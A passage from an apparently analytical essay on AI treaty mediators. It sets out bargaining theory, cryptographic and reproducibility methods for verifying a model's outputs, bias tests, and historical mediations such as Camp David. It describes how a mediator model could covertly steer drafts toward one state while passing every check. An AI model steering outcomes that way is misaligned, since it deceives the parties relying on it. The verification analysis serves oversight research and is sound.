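The two proposals have the same Nash product, about 4,631, because A's is a₁ × 0.9b₂ and B's is 0.9a₁ × b₂. Two different points on the frontier can have the same product only if the point with the highest product, the Nash solution, lies between them. When delay reduces payoffs less, each state has to offer the other nearly what the other would get by waiting to make its own proposal, so both proposals move closer to the Nash solution. With a discount factor of 0.99, the results are (60.4, 79.3) if A opens and (59.8, 80.1) if B does.

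Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky established the general result in 1986. As the loss from delay shrinks to zero, both proposals approach the Nash solution, which is (60,80) here, and it no longer matters who opens. So if A and B worry about who opens, they should shorten the rounds. An AI can check a draft and pass it on in minutes, but each government would still need time to consult its ministries, which would probably take up most of a round.

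This would be a strong argument for the Nash formula if the two states were equally patient. If A is twice as patient, meaning that delay reduces B's points at twice the rate it reduces A's, the limit is the treaty that maximises a × a × b, which counts A's gain twice. On the steeper stretch this product is a²(200 − 2a), which peaks at (66.7,66.7). This is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so A could defend its favourite formula by arguing that a patient negotiator would have won the same treaty.

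B would gain nothing from being twice as patient as A. The limit stays at (60,80) unless B is more than four times as patient as A, or A is more than one and a half times as patient as B, because at that corner each state has won its favourite issue and any further concession would be a large loss for the state making it. With a smoother frontier, any difference in patience would change the treaty, so a mediator that sets the timetable could favour the state with less to fear from delay, even if it never read a draft.

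#### Which fallback counts

Rubinstein's model also raises a question about the fallback number that formula mediators use. If A would have 30 points without a treaty, the Nash formula proposes (65,70). With alternating drafts, A's threat to walk out isn't believable, because A would give up about 60 points to get 30. As long as delay is the only penalty for refusing a draft, the result stays near (60,80).

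Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky contrasted this with talks that might collapse. If each refusal carries a small risk of ending the negotiations for good and leaving A with its 30 points, the fallback counts in full, and the limit is (65,70). The designer of a formula mediator has to decide which case describes A and B. That decision changes A's result by five points and B's by ten, though it could easily pass for a technical detail.

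#### Opening offers in practice

Real negotiators don't solve these equations, and making the first offer may help them for other reasons, such as its tendency to pull later offers toward it. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, negotiators who made the first offer did 0.42 standard deviations better than those who responded to it, and the size of the first offer correlated with the final terms at 0.62. Negotiators who made ambitious first offers got terms 1.14 standard deviations better than those who made moderate ones, but they reached fewer deals and left the other side less satisfied.

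After Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the advantage of going first was no longer reliably different from zero, but the correlation between the opening offer and the final terms remained. The effects were also smaller in negotiations over several issues (0.71 standard deviations for three or more issues, compared with 1.17 for one), which suggests that the opening draft of a long treaty would influence the result less than an opening price does. Nearly all the studies used written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. They also left out numbers suggested by third parties, so they are better evidence about alternating drafts than about a mediator's first text.

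### Ways to limit the mediator's influence

Tossing a coin is a good way to choose who opens alternating drafts, because the order matters little once the rounds are short, but it is a poor way to choose the first draft of a single negotiating text. Suppose the coin decides between (76,28) and (24,72), and the mediator then applies the method of improving directions. Before the toss, A can expect 60 points and B 61. Starting from the even split would guarantee them 66 and 68. The toss is impartial but leaves both sides worse off on average, because the frontier bulges outwards and so the average of two lopsided treaties is worse than a balanced one.

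The mediator could start from two texts, one written by each delegation, and improve them separately. A human mediator would have to hold the talks twice, but an AI would only have to ask more questions. The gap between the two final drafts would show the delegations how much the starting point matters. From (76,28) and (24,72), one draft ends with the ceiling more than halfway to where A wants it, and the other with the ceiling exactly where B wants it. If the mediator averages the two final drafts issue by issue and improves the result, it reaches (66,68), the same treaty as from the even split.

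But averaging leaves a moderate state worse off. If A writes the (76,28) draft and B demands everything, the same procedure ends at about (54,82). A would do better to demand everything too, which brings the result back to (66,68). Both delegations would work this out, so averaging their texts would amount to starting in the middle of every issue. Korhonen and colleagues rate the middle very poorly for resistance to extreme positions, because it moves when a state exaggerates what it wants. B could claim, for example, to want a ceiling twice as high as the one it needs.

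A fixed rule for each step, such as the method of improving directions, stops the mediator from steering the result through its revisions. As the table shows, it doesn't correct a first draft that favors one state. The weighted rule from Gupta and colleagues is meant to, though it may require a state to accept steps that hurt it. If the states fix both the first draft and the rule, the mediator has no discretion left. But the same answers then always lead to the same treaty, so the procedure is effectively a formula. Its one advantage over the usual formulas is that both states gain from every step.

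Even under a fixed rule, the result depends on how the mediator measures the issues, because the scale affects where each side's arrow points. The calculations so far treat the gap between the two states' wishes as the same distance for the ceiling as for access. If the mediator counted the ceiling gap as twice as long, the talks would go from the even split to about (68.5, 63.1) instead of (66, 68). A would want the longer scale and B the shorter one. The choice would change B's score by about five points, though, while about fifty depended on which of the two tilted drafts came first.

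## What each state could check for itself

A and B can fix the formula or the step rule, the first draft and the scale for the ceiling before the talks begin. They then have to find out whether the mediator kept to what they fixed. Neither government will take the other's word for it, and a developer's assurances won't go far with a government that distrusts the developer's home country. Each state would want to know four things:

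- whether the mediator used the agreed rule
- whether it worked from the right inputs
- whether it applied the rule to those inputs correctly
- whether it steered the result wherever the rule left it a choice

A formula leaves the mediator almost no choice, so most of the doubt is about the inputs, whereas with a procedure it is mostly about the mediator's choices.

### Checking a formula's answer

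Finding the Nash solution of a large treaty can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the mediator proposes (60,80). A checker scores any treaty by multiplying A's points by 80, B's gain under the proposal, and B's points by 60, A's gain, then adding the results. The proposal scores 80 × 60 + 60 × 80 = 9,600. The other corners of the frontier score 8,000 for (100,0) and 6,000 for (0,100), and the worst swap scores 4,400. Every possible treaty in the example is a mixture of these four, so its score is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed 9,600.

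This proves that (60,80) has the highest Nash product. If two numbers add up to no more than 9,600, their product is largest when both are 4,800. For a treaty worth a to A and b to B, the two numbers are 80a and 60b, so

80a × 60b ≤ 4,800 × 4,800

Dividing both sides by 80 × 60 gives a × b ≤ 4,800, which is the product at (60,80).

A state could also use the same sums to catch a mediator that skewed its answer. Suppose the mediator proposes (54,82), which lies on the frontier and looks reasonable. The weights are now 82 for A's points and 54 for B's. The proposal scores 8,856 and the treaty at (60,80) scores 9,240, so the proposal isn't the Nash solution.

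A treaty with 25 issues is hardly more work to check if points add up across issues. The checker confirms that the treaty gives each issue to the side with more weighted points. In the example, access goes to A because it is worth 4,800 weighted points to A and 1,200 to B, and the ceiling goes to B because it is worth 3,200 to A and 4,800 to B. If the value of one clause depends on another, the checker has to search for a treaty with a higher total. Either state can run that search on its own computers, and finding one such treaty proves the mediator wrong.

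For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the checker confirms that each side gets the same fraction of the best outcome it could hope for and that the treaty is efficient. The treaty (66.7, 66.7) is efficient because, when A's points count double, it scores 200 and no other treaty scores more.

### What the sums leave open

The checker needs both states' scores, but each state has good reason to hide its own. State A could confirm that the mediator recorded A's scores correctly, but it would have to trust the scores attributed to State B.

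The mediator also has to turn interviews into those tables. If it uses a language model for this, checking the sums doesn't test the model's judgment. Suppose the model scores B's answers as 30 points for access and 70 for the ceiling, when B's true scores are 20 and 80. The Kalai–Smorodinsky treaty then gives A 63.6 points, down from 66.7, and gives B 72.7 by its true scores, even though every sum is correct.

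The Nash solution is less sensitive to errors in the points. It gives the same treaty as long as A puts at least half its points on access and B puts at least half on the ceiling, so a ten-point error changes nothing. But it is more sensitive to a model that too readily accepts A's claims about its fallback, and B could not tell whether the model had questioned A as sceptically as it questioned B.

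At most, a state can check that the mediator treated the other side's answers as the agreed rule requires, because no check can establish that a delegation told the truth about what its government wants.

### Computing on secret inputs

Cryptographers have tools for checking a calculation without seeing what went into it. Three of them would be useful to A and B.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. B runs its table of scores and a long random number through a function, then publishes the short fingerprint it returns. Nobody can work out the scores from the fingerprint, and B can't find a different table that matches it. If both states commit before the mediator proposes anything, neither can adjust its scores afterwards, and the mediator can't alter them unnoticed. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the software in the same way.

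Secure multiparty computation lets the two states do the calculation together without showing each other their numbers. Suppose they need the total of A's 60 points and B's 80 as one step in a longer calculation, and they agree to drop the thousands from every sum. B splits its 80 into two random-looking numbers, 613 and 467, which add up to 80 under that rule. It gives A the 613 and keeps the 467. A splits its 60 into 812 and 248, gives B the 248 and keeps the 812. Each state then adds the two numbers it holds, so A gets 425 and B gets 715. Those add up to 140, and neither state has seen the other's score. They don't have to reveal the total either, because they can carry the 425 and the 715 into the next step. Any calculation can be broken down into adding, multiplying and comparing, though multiplying and comparing take extra rounds of messages.

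*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to prove to another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond the proof itself. A mediator that had seen both tables could attach such a proof to its proposal, showing that the proposed treaty has the highest weighted total under the scores behind the two published fingerprints. This would be easy to prove because the calculation is only a handful of multiplications.

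However, even if the inputs stay secret, a state can sometimes work out the other's priorities from the treaty. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A knows that it got 66.7 points and that B must have got the same. A can also see that B kept five sixths of its wish on the ceiling, so B must value the whole ceiling at 80. From the Nash treaty, A can infer only that B put at least half its points on the ceiling. With 25 issues, A would learn much less under either rule.

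### How far these methods reach for language models

The formula is a small calculation, but the interviewer is a language model, and running a capable one means calculating with billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The states might want cryptography both to hide the interview from whoever runs the model and to prove that the agreed model ran.

Hiding the interview is still far too slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most tests stop at the scale of BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards. The first system to handle 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about three and a half days. The system also assumes that its three participants may snoop but will all follow the protocol, which rival states would not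 assume about each other. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee, a two-party system, at about eight minutes per token on a model of the same size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) estimates that private computation has an overhead of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times ordinary use. A token that ordinarily takes 30 milliseconds would then take between half a minute and 50 minutes.

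Proving that the right model ran now takes much less computation than it used to. In 2025, zkGPT, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. By November 2026, two research groups had published systems that handle models people actually use.

| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
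|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MB | 19 s |

The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper also describes a method that checks a run in about 12 milliseconds, but the method replaces the cryptographic guarantee with "separability assumptions", and an intelligence service would have strong reasons to try to break those assumptions.

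FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters and then proves that each reply came from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as producing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). This is still a large improvement on earlier work. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

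FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved runs of up to 16,384 tokens, including the rule for ending a reply and any random choices, as long as a published seed fixes them. A run of about 32,000 tokens exhausted the memory of Solberg's graphics processor. He estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which would be negligible for two governments negotiating a treaty. The length limit is a bigger obstacle, because interviews about 25 issues would run to far more than 16,384 tokens.

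Both systems prove statements about a whole-number version of a model, and that version may choose different words from the original. Solberg's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions and scores 1.4 percentage points lower on a standard knowledge test. This difference matters less to A and B than to a company with existing customers, because the two states could agree that the whole-number version is the mediator.

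The more serious problem is that these systems don't keep the interviews private. FlashProve hides the model's parameters, but anyone who checks a proof needs the prompt and the reply. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends them for open models and for auditors. A and B would probably insist on an open model, but they want to keep their conversations with it private. With today's systems, each state can check that the agreed model conducted its own interview, but not the other's. In principle, a proof could treat the transcript as another committed secret and show that the agreed model turned B's sealed interview into B's sealed scores. Neither system does this yet.

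There has been some progress on keeping a client's inputs private while proving that the model was run correctly. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, preprint, August 2026) describes a protocol that lets a client use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while storing only 179 MB, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. The protocol serves one client and one server, whereas a mediator has two clients who distrust each other.

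Special hardware offers a way to check with less computation. Some processors can run software in a sealed area and sign a statement of what ran there. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of only 4–8% in throughput on one Nvidia processor. But a state can trust the signature only as far as it trusts the chip and its maker. If the maker is in State A, State B will reasonably ask what A's government could have required of the maker.

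### Getting the same answer twice

A state that has the model could also run it again and compare the outputs. This works only if the same input always gives exactly the same output, and with ordinary settings it often doesn't, even when the model makes no random choices. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number may give 0, while subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny difference like this can change one word of the output, which can then change every word after it.

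Two things change the order. One is the number of requests the machine handles at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user's prompt can share a batch with other people's, and that the batch size changes how the machine splits up its sums. The company Thinking Machines Lab fixed this in 2025 and got identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the fix reduced throughput by about 61.5% at first, and the team behind the serving software SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%.

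The other is the hardware, which matters more to two states with separate data centres. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions in advance and got identical results from three generations of Nvidia processors. Their result covers the model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications) and doesn't extend to chips from other makers. Solberg's whole-number model avoids the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

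By late 2026, two governments could afford the engineering needed to reproduce a model's output exactly. Exact reproduction shows that nobody swapped the model or edited its output, but it doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because a biased model's output can be reproduced just as exactly.

### Checking a procedure

An ordinary program can log much of what a procedural mediator promises, so the states can confirm that each had its turn and the same time to respond, that both received the same draft at the same moment, and that the record still contains what they said. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, and the states can detect this by comparing the log with their own copies. For private sessions, the mediator can publish the length and number of questions without the content. Under alternating drafts, the states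 can check almost everything from the log, because they write every word of every draft themselves.

A mediator can favour one side even if the log of its single negotiating text is perfect. Suppose the current draft is an even split, with a score of 50 for each state, and the mediator considers two revisions. Both move access to 85% of A's wish. The first also moves the ceiling slightly towards B, to 40% of A's wish, and scores 67 for A and 51 for B. The second moves the ceiling all the way to B's wish and scores 51 for A and 83 for B. Both revisions respond to each side's complaints and leave both states better off. If the mediator picks the second, A sees its score rise from 50 to 51 and has no reason to object, because it doesn't know that 67 was available. A biased mediator could do this at every step.

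A fixed step rule would take that choice away. Under the method of improving directions, the draft moves halfway between the two states' preferred directions, so anyone who knows both directions can recompute the step. But each state knows only its own. A can infer B's direction, which must lie at the same angle on the other side of the step, and so learn something about B's priorities. A can't verify the inference, though, because any step that helps A fits some possible direction for B. To make the steps checkable, the states could make sealed commitments to their directions before each step and reveal them after signing, or the mediator could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would again cover only a few multiplications. Under a fixed rule, however, the mediator can no longer respond to objections in words, which is how it might have learned that B was worried about projects it had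 already started.

#### Swapping the names

If the mediator revises a draft in words, the states have no arithmetic to recompute, so they would have to test its behaviour. For example, they could take the record of a negotiation, swap the two states' names throughout, and run the mediator again. An even-handed mediator should then give each state what it gave the other before. Researchers have measured national bias in language models, and this test could reveal it. If the model's output is reproducible, a single pair of runs shows exactly which clauses changed. Otherwise the states need many runs of each version to separate bias from chance.

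Real states are hard to disguise, though. A record that mentions a particular border, alliance or past war would identify B under any name, and a swapped version might make no sense. The states could run the test on invented disputes before the talks, but a model could treat the real dispute differently.

The test also misses a bias towards positions. Suppose the model learned from a large literature that praises intrusive inspection, so its drafts tend to include more of it. Swapping the states' names would not reveal this, because the model favours whichever state wants inspectors. To catch the bias, the testers would have to compare the drafts with some standard for how much inspection a fair treaty would contain, and a procedural mediator is supposed to work without one.

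#### Running separate copies

Each state could also run its own copy of the mediator. If every revision depends only on the shared drafts and on criticism that both sides can read, each state can feed that record into its copy and compare the resulting draft with the mediator's word for word. This would detect any tampering with the mediator during the talks. But it rules out confidential interviews, because A's copy would need whatever B had told the mediator.

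A state with a copy could also test thousands of versions of its own complaints and submit the ones that pull the draft furthest in its direction. A formula mediator has the same weakness, since a state can try out different answers to the interviewer. If both states do this, the one with more computing power probably gains, which is a problem when the talks are about limiting computing power.

The mediator could also explain each revision in writing, but a model's written reasoning is not dependable evidence of its motives.

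### The case for secrecy

Most of these checks would be easy if the states opened everything to each other, but *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) gives a good argument against doing so. In its model of crisis mediation, a mediator with no army or money can prevent wars by controlling who learns what.

In this example, two states dispute a prize worth 100 points, and a war would destroy 15 of them. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If two states of equal strength fight, each can expect 42.5 points. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state can expect 60 and the weak one 25. A strong state that has learned nothing about its opponent expects 51.25 points from war, so it will refuse an even split. If the states share no information, they can achieve peace at most half the time.

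The mediator asks each state in private whether it is strong. For these numbers, the best rule in the model works like this:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes 50 points each.
- If one says it is strong, it proposes 60 for the strong state and 40 for the weak one five times in eight, and 50 each the rest of the time.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50 each half the time. Otherwise it quits, and they fight.

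Because the answers stay secret, a strong state that receives a proposal of 50 points can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. From the public odds, it can work out that the chance of a weak opponent is 3/7. Fighting is therefore worth 3/7 × 60 + 4/7 × 42.5 = 50 points, so the strong state gains nothing by refusing. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would refuse and fight, because fighting would be worth 60 points.

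Because the mediator may quit, a weak state gains nothing on average by claiming to be strong. The lie sometimes gets it 60 points but also risks a war against a truly strong state, so it can expect 46.9 points whether it lies or tells the truth.

War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 12.5% of the time. Hörner and colleagues compare this with an arbitrator who can enforce an award. With these numbers, the arbitrator would always give a strong state 56.25 points against a weak one. The strong state would rather fight if it could, because the award shows that it would win 60. A mediator can't enforce such an award, but it can sometimes propose 60 and sometimes 50. These proposals give the strong state 56.25 on average, and it has no reason to refuse either one. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the best mediator prevents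 exactly as many wars as the best arbitrator.

#### What transparency would cost

Suppose each state insists on reading the other's answers to check the mediator's work. A strong state would know when it faced a weak one and would always hold out for 60. Weak states would do worse by being honest, so more of them would be tempted to bluff. To deter bluffing, talks between two self-declared strong states would have to fail four times in five instead of one time in two, and the risk of war would rise from 12.5% to 20%.

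When war is very costly compared with what a strong state could win by it, the best mediator also hides an opponent's weakness from a state that says it is weak. To do this, it sometimes proposes an unequal split to two weak states. Otherwise a strong state could pretend to be weak, learn from an even split that its opponent really was weak, and attack.

Opening the record after the signing, as the sealed directions would require, may not be safe either. A strong state that had settled for 50 points might leave the treaty if it learned a year later that its opponent had been weak. The model ends when the states accept, so it doesn't cover this.

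Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator may do no better than direct talks unless it can commit to quitting when peace is still possible. An AI following a fixed rule might keep that commitment, but A and B would have to resist restarting it even with war as the alternative. The advantage of mediation also depends on what the states are uncertain about. Hörner and colleagues assume uncertainty about who would win, but when Fey and Ramsay studied states uncertain about each other's costs of war, private mediation did no better than direct talks. Hörner and colleagues also compare mediation with fairly simple forms of direct talks, and longer exchanges might narrow the gap.

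Their mediator has to keep each state's answers secret, but its rule can be public. The model works only if both states know the odds in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation let a state check that the mediator followed the rule without seeing what the other side said. The lottery also has to be checkable without revealing the draw, because a state that knew the draw could sometimes infer its opponent's strength from the proposal. Each state would contribute a secret random number, and the computation would combine them without showing either state the result.

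A mediator that applies published odds to private reports is close to a formula mediator, but a single negotiating text with private interviews can also hide one side's weakness from the other. Alternating drafts can't do this because they give the mediator nothing confidential to filter, which is also why they are the easiest design to check.

| What to check | Design | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
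| The mediator used the agreed rule | Formula | Both states | Compare the software's fingerprint with the published one, then do the weighted sums or check a zero-knowledge proof |
| | Procedure | Both states | Compare the fingerprint and read the shared log |
| The inputs were right | Formula | Each state, for its own scores only | Inspect its own table and rerun its own interview. Nobody can confirm that the other side was sincere |
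| | Procedure | Each state, for its own words only | Compare the log with its own copy |
| The mediator applied the rule correctly | Formula | Anyone with both tables, or either state without them | Weighted sums, or a zero-knowledge proof on committed scores |
| | Procedure | Both states | Check turns, times and identical drafts in the log. Recompute the steps if the rule is fixed and the directions are open or proved |
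| The mediator didn't steer | Formula | Each state, in part | Name-swap tests of the interviewer. The formula itself leaves almost no room |
| | Procedure | Both states, in part | Name-swap tests before the talks, and separate copies if nothing is confidential. With private interviews and free drafting, nobody can check fully |

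## What states have accepted as impartial

In September 1978, Egypt and Israel accepted private interviews and free drafting, the parts of a mediation that are hardest to check. For thirteen days, President Jimmy Carter went back and forth between their delegations at Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, while his officials wrote most of the drafts. Both states signed the resulting agreement even though they had reason to doubt that he was impartial.

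### Camp David

Wright (2019), in *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, describes Carter arriving as a facilitator who hoped that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, would find the good in each other. Their meetings were so hostile that he had to separate them. Carter hadn't planned to write anything, but on the fourth day he told both leaders that the Americans would produce a text.

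Harold Saunders, a US assistant secretary of state, drafted *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David* on 9 September. He worded it as a finished agreement between Egypt and Israel and left the closing date blank.

The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* lists who saw which paper and when. The Israelis received Saunders's draft first, on the afternoon of 10 September, and their ministers argued over it with Carter until three the next morning. The Americans revised it in response to Israel's proposals before showing it to Sadat, whose delegation complained that it retreated from earlier American positions. Carter himself drafted a separate paper on the Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had occupied since 1967, and took it to Sadat first. Sadat asked for two changes. On 13 September Carter spent nearly eleven hours revising the main text with one adviser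 from each side.

In *Symposium Book Club*, a mediation scholar discussing Wright's account with Matz says that the two sides accepted the twenty-third draft. Carter didn't follow the textbook version of the single negotiating text, in which the parties may only criticise the draft. Both delegations submitted written amendments, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance kept a master copy recording which of Israel's changes the Americans had accepted.

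Carter also put heavy pressure on both sides. When he presented the first draft, he warned that Begin would be blamed if the talks failed. When Sadat ordered a helicopter to take him home, Carter threatened to break off relations with Egypt and end their friendship. Matz says that Carter used the text "like a hammer" on whichever side failed to move. In terms of the bargaining problem, Carter was making each side's fallback worse, which an AI mediator of either design cannot do.

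Wright's account of the outcome makes it possible to see which of Saunders's clauses lasted.

| Clause in the first American draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Egypt regains full sovereignty over the Sinai | Israel gave back the whole peninsula, including the oil fields and its settlements |
| The preamble rejects acquiring territory by war, citing UN Resolution 242 | After Begin objected, Carter moved the resolution to an appendix |
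| No new Israeli settlements during the negotiations | Carter expected a letter from Begin about this and didn't get it |
| Later talks will produce an agreement on Jerusalem | A side letter referred to past American statements without quoting them |
| Palestinians have legitimate rights and will elect their own government | The phrase "legitimate rights" survived, with little to back it up |

Egypt and Israel kept the parts that they could trade with each other. Nobody in the talks represented the Palestinians, who lost most of theirs, and Stein (2010) notes that Palestinian self-rule did not begin until after the Oslo Accords of 1993. Wright reports that neither state has violated the peace treaty that followed in 1979, so by the usual measure the mediation was a great success. A formula would also have left out the Palestinians, since it multiplies or compares only the gains of the two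 sides that supply the scores.

At Camp David, neither delegation could check what Carter told the other or how he used what he heard. Sadat had given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make. *A case study of mediation as a method of International conflict resolution* (Bercovitch, 1986) mentions that Begin's advisers were convinced the Americans had bugged the cottages, which American officials denied. Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, kept a file of the successive drafts, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the American notes of the conversations are only summaries. The Center for Israel Education compared them with Israeli transcripts and found them incomplete.

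The gap in the record mattered most on the final Saturday night, when Carter believed that Begin had agreed to halt settlement construction. Wright can't say whether the missing letter was due to misunderstanding, deceit or second thoughts. An AI mediator could keep a log approved by both sides, which would at least have established what Begin promised.

On 15 September, Sadat also said he didn't want to sign a text with Carter alone if Begin refused, because it would become the starting point for further compromises in any later negotiation. An AI mediator's log would make this problem worse, because a draft recorded word for word would be just as easy to hold against the side that had accepted it as a signed text.

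### Whether a mediator has to be impartial

The political scientists Saadia Touval and William Zartman argued in the 1980s that states accept mediators for what they can deliver, and that a mediator close to one side can often get concessions from that side. Camp David fits this argument well. By Wright's account, Sadat was mainly trying to replace Israel as America's best friend in the region, and Begin to avoid the blame for failure. Each could concede things to the United States that he couldn't concede to the other.

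In "Which Side Are You On?" (2003), Andrew Kydd used game theory to argue that a biased mediator can also be easier to believe. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose State A can sign a treaty worth 50 points now or hold out for one worth 80. Holding out works if State B is bluffing about its readiness to walk away. If B is serious, the talks collapse and A gets nothing. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is serious, so holding out is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 points on average, and A holds out.

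A mediator who knew B's intentions could save the talks by warning A whenever B was serious. But A would have no reason to believe a mediator who only wanted a signature, because that mediator would give the same warning when B was bluffing. If the mediator wanted what A wanted, it would give the warning only when it was true, so A would believe it and sign. B has no reason to object to this bias. If B is serious, it gets a treaty instead of a collapse, and if it is bluffing, A was going to hold out anyway.

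The argument is weaker for software. Kydd's mediator needs a bias because nothing else stops it from lying, but a program that follows a published rule can be honest without taking sides if both states can verify the rule. However, the mediator in the example also has to know whether B is serious. A great power might learn that from its intelligence services. An AI would have to ask B, and B would say yes unless the rule left it worse off for bluffing, as Hörner and colleagues' rule does.

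Robert Rauchhaus replied in 2006 that impartial mediators can be credible too, and found that they generally did better than biased ones in past conflicts. Kydd himself argued the same year that bias is a handicap when the mediator's job is to build trust between the two sides rather than to warn one of them. But Isak Svensson (2009) found that biased mediators in civil wars were more likely to produce agreements with protections such as power-sharing. He suggested that neutral mediators tend to hurry the parties because they mostly want the war to end.

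Kyle Beardsley and colleagues (2006) sorted mediators into three styles, using data on several hundred international crises since 1918. Facilitators keep the sides talking, formulators propose terms, and manipulators use pressure and rewards. Manipulators did the most to produce formal agreements, while facilitators did the most to reduce tension in the longer run. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2003) studied both historical crises and simulated ones, in which people played the negotiators. They also found that mediators who could apply pressure got better results than those who only facilitated.

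These findings are hard to apply directly, because mediators choose which crises to enter, and a great power may apply pressure only where it expects pressure to work. But they pose a problem for both designs of AI mediator. An AI can keep the sides talking or propose terms, but it has no aid to offer and no friendship to withdraw. If its developer's home government backed it, it would gain that leverage but lose its claim to be impartial. If no government backed it, one state might still suspect it of favoring the other, and would get none of the benefits that made Carter's bias tolerable.

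### The chairmen's texts at the Law of the Sea conference

A better comparison for a mediator without power is the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Around 150 states tried to agree on rules for fishing, navigation, pollution and mining, and none had the power over the others that Carter had over Egypt and Israel at Camp David. *Negotiating by Consensus* calls the conference a major international experiment in consensus decision-making.

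*Parliamentary Diplomacy* (Friedheim, 1976) explains why the conference couldn't simply vote. A sovereign state isn't bound by rules it hasn't consented to, and a majority that outvotes an important state usually can't enforce the result. Beesley, Canada's ambassador to the conference, recalls in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that two rival groups, the coastal states and the landlocked or badly placed ones, used to call out their numbers to each other to show that each had enough votes to block the other. Neither expected to win a vote, but each wanted to make the other negotiate.

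The delegates also insisted on a single package. An earlier conference in 1958 had produced several separate conventions, and Canada ratified only the one it liked. This time, small working groups settled one issue at a time, but each settlement depended on all the others. Journalists who saw five issues settled out of dozens reported failure each time.

The conference tried something close to the single negotiating text to get from dozens of rival proposals to one document. In 1975 it asked the chairmen of its three main committees each to write an informal text as a basis for negotiation, not as anyone's agreed position. The chairmen revised these texts in 1976, and the conference merged them into one composite text in 1977. Every delegation could read every version, but none could check how a chairman had weighed the private conversations behind it.

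This arrangement gave the chairmen a lot of discretion, and the states eventually decided it was too much. Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the committee on mining the deep seabed. In 1977 he issued a text that departed from a compromise reached in informal talks, and the American delegation denounced it. The next year the conference kept the single text but ruled that no one person could change it on his own initiative. A change had to come out of the negotiations or have widespread support in the full conference. If an AI mediator revised drafts at its own discretion, states would probably demand the same limit after its first unpopular revision.

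The states didn't require chairmen to be disinterested. Beesley chaired the conference's drafting committee while representing Canada, which mines nickel on land and had good reason to fear cheap nickel from the seabed. The conference chose other chairmen for their personal qualities and had them bring together groups whose interests clashed. Delegates accepted a chairman's national interests as long as every delegate could object to his text.

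The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States had insisted on a vote and then voted no. Beesley thought this had damaged the consensus process, and said some delegations were still trying to repair it. Nine years of careful procedure had produced a text that nearly every state could accept, but not the United States, which had the most money to invest in seabed mining.

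### A charter for a Cold War institute

The same method worked more easily for the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East–West institute that Raiffa helped to found. Several rough proposals were in circulation and the process had become confusing, so the representatives asked Sir Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist, to merge them into one working text that left many questions open. The negotiators then adjusted the open points towards their preferences until everyone could accept the whole text. The Soviet side accepted Zuckerman although he came from a close ally of the United States.

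All the parties could check his work, because they had both the proposals and the text. They also had little to lose, since a bad charter would have resulted in a poorly run research centre.

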